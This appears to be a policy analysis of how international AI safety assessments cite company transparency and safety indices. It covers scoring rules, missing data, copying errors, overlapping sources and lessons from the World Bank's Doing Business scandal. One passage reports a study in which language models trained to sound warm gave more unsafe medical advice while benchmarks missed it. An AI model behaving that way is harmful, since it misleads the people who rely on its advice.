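| Bengio and colleagues | A study of earlier voluntary commitments | Companies fulfilled their commitments unevenly |
| United Nations | Stanford's AI Index, 2026 | In 2025, 59 notable models came from the United States, 35 from China and 13 from elsewhere, and 91% came from the private sector |
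| United Nations | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 | Assurance that AI is safe depends largely on developers' goodwill |
| United Nations | OECD.AI index | What AI capacity consists of |
| United Nations | Epoch Capabilities Index | The best models have improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 |

The study of voluntary commitments is probably the one by Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House. If so, it is the only one of these sources that scores companies. Bengio and colleagues write that the study found uneven fulfilment and infer that companies will probably vary in how well they keep voluntary promises. Wang and colleagues, however, scored only what companies had published, so their finding applies to the public evidence of fulfilment, not to the companies' conduct.

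Elsewhere, a score would support a claim better than the source cited for it. The United Nations panel writes that leading developers have begun to restrict the release of models that exceed their own risk thresholds, and cites four policy documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These documents show what the companies plan to do at a threshold, which is weaker evidence than a record of what they have done. The panel then claims that nobody outside the companies verifies the thresholds, and cites two Anthropic publications about its Mythos model and a related security project. SaferAI has more direct evidence, since it found that none of twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

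Scores could also make general statements more precise. Bengio and colleagues write that publishing the results of pre-deployment tests in a model card has become common practice. That is true of capability tests, which twelve of the thirteen companies in the 2025 transparency index published, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

In a table on openness, the United Nations panel lists "Nothing substantial" as open in proprietary models. This is roughly right for the model files, but readers could take it as a judgement on disclosure. On the transparency index, closed developers score no worse on average than most open ones.

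In September 2025, the OECD analysed 20 of the reports that organisations had filed under the G7's Hiroshima process. It grouped their stated practices by theme, without scoring the organisations. This gives companies less reason to refuse to take part and avoids reducing long answers to a number. But it shows only which practices are common among volunteers, and a government that wants to compare two companies still has to read both reports.

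### Errors that enter along the way

Stanford's AI Index is secondary evidence, including when it reports transparency scores. Help Net Security's article on the 2026 edition mentions that the average score fell from 58 to 40. If the UN panel took that figure from the AI Index, it would be three steps away from the companies, which published documents that the transparency team scored and the AI Index then summarised. The AI Index is also not an independent check on the scores, because Stanford HAI is home to both projects.

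An error can enter at each step. For 2024, Bengio and colleagues give the United States 64.5% of notable models, China 24.2% and the rest of the world 12.3%, which adds up to 101%. The first two figures match 40 and 15 models out of 62, which would leave seven models, or 11.3%, for the rest of the world. That error is harmless, but a one-digit error in copying a transparency score could change Amazon's 39 to 49 and put the company ahead of Anthropic.

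Figures from different editions are also hard to compare. The panel's counts for 2025 give the United States 55% of notable models, apparently a drop of almost ten points in a year, while the total rose from about 62 models to 107. Epoch AI selects notable models by criteria such as citations, cost and historical significance, so an author would have to check whether Epoch applied them the same way in both years before writing that the American share fell.

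### Rules for sources

Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk next to references that an AI company published or that its staff mostly wrote, so readers can see when a claim depends on a company's word. The references to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all have asterisks.

This rule does not cover disclosure indices. Companies prepared seven of the thirteen reports behind the 2025 transparency scores, and the Future of Life Institute uses companies' survey answers in its index. But a reference to either index would have no asterisk, because a university and a non-profit published them. A second symbol for outside sources that rely mainly on company statements would solve this.

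The United Nations panel describes its approach in more general terms, as documenting evidence, consensus and disagreement. Its members agree broadly with the report without endorsing every point. The reference list includes journal articles, Reuters stories, company blog posts and an OpenAI communication about a funding round. The panel will have to decide how much weight to give such sources before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027. The panel also plans a brief on governance instruments and how to evaluate whether they work, for which disclosure scores would be an obvious source.

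The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has more detailed rules. Its authors give priority to peer-reviewed literature. They may also use reports from governments, companies, research institutes and international organisations, but take on extra responsibility for checking the quality of each source. The IPCC generally doesn't accept newspapers and magazines as sources of scientific information, and it rules out blogs and social media.

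The IPCC tightened its procedures after wrongly stating in its 2007 report that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by WWF, a conservation group, which had taken it from a magazine article. The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010.

Under these rules, the AI indices would have different standing. Wan and colleagues published their paper on the transparency index in a peer-reviewed journal, while the Future of Life Institute publishes its grades itself. Assessment authors would still need to check the numbers in peer-reviewed work. The paper by Wan and colleagues, for example, gives conflicting totals for Anthropic and Meta.

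Assessments of AI couldn't adopt the IPCC's rules unchanged, because companies replace their models faster than journals review papers and often announce safety policies on their blogs. A company's blog post is a primary source for what the company promised, so an assessment could cite it for that, but not as proof that the company kept the promise.

### Checks for composite scores

The OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on constructing composite indicators in 2008. It sets out ten steps, including choosing a theoretical framework, handling missing data, setting weights, testing how much the results depend on such choices, and returning to the underlying data. An assessment team can turn the main steps into questions to ask before citing a score.

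| Question | Transparency index, 2025 | AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | SaferAI's paper, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can readers see the individual scores? | Yes | Only domain grades | Yes, with reasons |
| Who decides the weights? | Every indicator counts the same | Each reviewer, within a domain | SaferAI |
| How often do two scorers agree? | 89.4% of items | The institute doesn't publish this | Nobody scored the same items twice |
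| Can readers test other weights? | Yes | Only between domains, and roughly | Yes |
| What happens when a company publishes nothing? | It gets a zero | Reviewers decide, and often give an F | It gets a zero, or no score if it has no framework |

How an index treats missing information affects which claims its scores can support. A transparency index measures disclosure, so zero is the right score for a missing answer. A safety grade should describe a developer's practices, which a missing answer leaves unknown.

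Suppose a company averages 2.0 in two of the six domains of the AI Safety Index and publishes nothing relevant to the other four. If the reviewers give it an F in those four, its overall score is 0.67. If its unpublished practices deserve an A in all four, the correct score is 3.33. The low figure is probably closer to the correct one, because companies have reasons to advertise good safety work. But a reader who sees only 0.67 can't tell that four of the six grades are guesses.

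### The case of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index shows how a widely cited score can go wrong. From 2003 the Bank scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to start and run a company, and it eventually ranked 190 economies. Governments set targets for their rank and changed their laws to reach them.

In 2020 the World Bank suspended its Doing Business index because it had found irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired to investigate, reported in September 2021 that China had been about to fall from 78th to 85th place in the 2018 edition. According to the firm, senior officials put pressure on the staff, who changed some of the inputs to keep China in 78th place. When the changes were made, the Bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital.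 One official named in the report disputed its account. The Bank ended the index the same month.

Critics had found problems before then. Chile's rank fell under one government and rose under another, largely because the Bank kept changing its method, and in 2018 the Bank's chief economist publicly apologised to Chile. The Bank also sold advice to governments on improving the business rules it scored.

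AI indices have some of the same weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42 write a safety framework and then scored it, and Stanford has partnerships with Google and IBM. Only nine of the transparency index's 100 questions stayed the same in 2025, so a company can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its conduct, as Chile did.

Publishing the individual scores is the main protection against tampering. Outsiders who saw only China's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index could not tell that staff had changed a few inputs. Raising a company's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index by seven points would require changing seven published answers, which anyone could compare with the company's report. Outsiders can't check the Future of Life Institute's confidential grades this way. Nobody has reported tampering with any of the AI indices. But the pressure on their teams would increase if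 governments began to use the scores in procurement or regulation, and citations in international assessments could encourage that.

### Five claims that a score might support

How far an assessment can rely on a score depends on what its authors want to claim.

An individual score is good evidence that a document discloses a certain fact, because two people read the document against a written rule. It is still better to use the score to find the document and then cite the document. For instance, IBM's point for training compute rests on a figure for an older model. Nobody outside the company can confirm the chip-hours behind that figure, so an assessment should write that IBM "reported" it.

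An assessment can cite the scores to show that one company discloses more than another if both scores come from the same edition and the gap is larger than the scorers' disagreements would produce. On the transparency index, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is large enough, but Google's lead over Amazon isn't. Anthropic's lead probably understates the difference, because OpenAI wrote its own report and Anthropic didn't, and writing one tends to raise a company's score.

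The claim should also specify which subject the score covers, because Writer scores higher than Anthropic overall but lower on risks and safeguards, the subjects most relevant to a safety report.

A company's total scores from two editions of an index are weak evidence that its disclosure fell. The evidence is much stronger if a newer company document leaves out a fact that an older one gives, regardless of how the total changed.

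No current score supports the claim that one company is safer than another. The transparency index doesn't measure safety, and the Future of Life Institute's grades are experts' opinions of mostly public evidence. The institute also uses benchmark results, but benchmarks can miss unsafe behavior. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard benchmarks.

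The United Nations panel adds that evaluators should test the system people use, including its tools, environment and users. A grade for a whole company doesn't reflect these differences, since one company may offer the same model as a consumer chatbot and as an agent that can run code. Assessors could accurately write that seven experts, relying mostly on public evidence, rated Anthropic's safety practices above Meta's in July 2026.

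A zero shows only that the scorers found no published evidence that met their rule, not that the practice does not exist. Wang and colleagues gave Apple and Nvidia a zero on protecting model weights, but the companies are very unlikely to leave such valuable files unprotected. Searches also miss published evidence, as the transparency team's AI agent showed.

Some promises are not on a company's own website. Bengio and colleagues report that 17 Chinese companies made safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024. A team that searched only the companies' own sites could wrongly report that some had made no pledge.

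A missing disclosure is more informative when a law requires publication. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks, so a covered company with no public framework may be breaking the law. Even then, an assessment should give the date of the search, because the company could publish a framework the next day.

### Whether to cite the scores at all

The best argument for citing the scores is that assessment authors have few alternatives. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Without an index, authors have to collect examples of secrecy or openness themselves, and may pick the striking ones.

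An index can show how common a practice is among a fixed set of companies. Bengio and colleagues write that companies usually limit what they share about their training data. The transparency team asked thirteen companies the same five questions about the properties of those data, and eight earned no points. Readers can look up which eight, and what each company had or hadn't disclosed. The companies also had a chance to reply before the team published, so a zero is less likely to be a simple oversight. Someone gathering examples for one paragraph of a long report would rarely do all this.

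One argument against using the scores as secondary evidence is that they can give company claims more authority than they deserve, since most of those claims are unverified. The scores also don't distinguish good reasons for secrecy from bad ones, so a company that discloses nothing gets a zero either way. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies may withhold information about their training data to protect intellectual property or keep their models secure, but warn that silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

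The publishers have interests too, and some of them help to write the assessments. Rishi Bommasani and Sayash Kapoor, of the transparency index, were in the writing group of the *International AI Safety Report*. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI was one of its chapter leads, and Stuart Russell, who grades companies for the Future of Life Institute, was a senior adviser. They are obvious choices because few others know the subject as well, but when an assessment cites an index, someone outside the index team should decide how much weight it gets.

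Eight of the twelve developers that SaferAI scored, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also reviewed the *International AI Safety Report* before publication. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over which comments to accept. Reviewers can catch factual mistakes, but a company with a low score has a reason to object to the report citing it.

On balance, the individual scores are worth citing alongside their dates and the original documents. The totals are useful mainly for showing how widely companies differ, and need much more explanation than a summary for ministers usually has room for.

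### One document, counted several times

Agreement between sources is a sound sign that a claim is true only if the sources have separate evidence. Assessment teams often rely on agreement, but disclosure indices often draw on the same evidence.

For example, an author could find six publications that describe OpenAI's risk thresholds, but all six would depend on the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy on dangerous capabilities. SaferAI scored the framework, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded it. The transparency index has an indicator on risk thresholds, which OpenAI sets out in the framework. OpenAI also pointed to the framework in its answers under the Hiroshima process. Bengio and colleagues summarise it in a table, and the United Nations panel cites it directly.

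Suppose companies misdescribe their own practices in one document out of ten. If four sources each had a 10% chance of error and had gathered their evidence independently, all four would be wrong in one case in 10,000 (0.1⁴). If all four rely on the same document, they would all be wrong in one case in ten. An author who wrongly assumed independence would underestimate the chance that all four are wrong by a factor of 1,000.

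If three teams read a framework separately and agree on what the company promised, they probably haven't misread it, but their agreement isn't evidence that the company kept its promise. An assessment team should trace each source back to the original document and count the originals. For claims about conduct, it should look for evidence that the company didn't write, such as Hugging Face's report that someone had attacked its systems.

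The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel's assessment overlap in people as well as documents. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the report. The panel also cites the report for several of its main points, so the two assessments are less independent than a reader might expect from two international bodies.

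The United Nations panel's reference list also repeats at least sixteen works. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* is both reference 10 and reference 21, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index is both 18 and 39. This probably happened because forty people were writing quickly, and the panel could easily fix it. But anyone who judges the strength of the evidence by the number of references will overestimate it.

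### Rewriting a headline

Almost every part of the sentence "AI transparency fell by a third in 2025" would need correcting before it could be used in an assessment, although it seems to summarise the transparency index.

Saying that the average score fell by "a third" in 2025 overstates the drop. The average fell from 58 to 40.69, or 29.8%. Articles that cut the second figure to 40 put the drop at 31%, and rounding again gives "a third". "In 2025" is also imprecise, because the two editions came out in May 2024 and December 2025, and the second covers companies' flagship models as of May 2025.

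The phrase "AI transparency" is the biggest problem. Most of the fall in the average score between editions comes from the change in which companies the team scored. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by 11%. For the seven that wrote their own reports both times, the average fell by 3% and the median by 27%. Reporting only one of these percentages would mislead readers.

The individual answers are better evidence of what changed than the scores. An author can check the companies' own documents to see what AI21 Labs and Meta stopped publishing and what IBM added, and cite those documents alongside the index.

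With those corrections, the claim could read:

Some leading AI developers published less about their newest models in 2025 than about earlier models in 2024. Of nine companies that the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored in both its May 2024 and December 2025 editions, seven scored lower and two scored higher. Their average fell from 55 to 49 out of 100, but the index team had replaced or revised 91 of its 100 questions. AI21 Labs stopped reporting the size of its training data, and Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, while IBM disclosed more than before.

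If the author has room for only one sentence, the first is the one to keep, because the documents support it without the totals.

The IPCC also asks its authors to state how confident they are, based on the amount, quality and agreement of the evidence. An AI assessment could do the same. It could report high confidence that AI21 Labs and Meta withheld information of a kind they had published before, since anyone can compare the documents. It should report low confidence that developers as a whole disclosed less, because the evidence covers only nine companies, two of them improved, and hardly any of the questions stayed the same.
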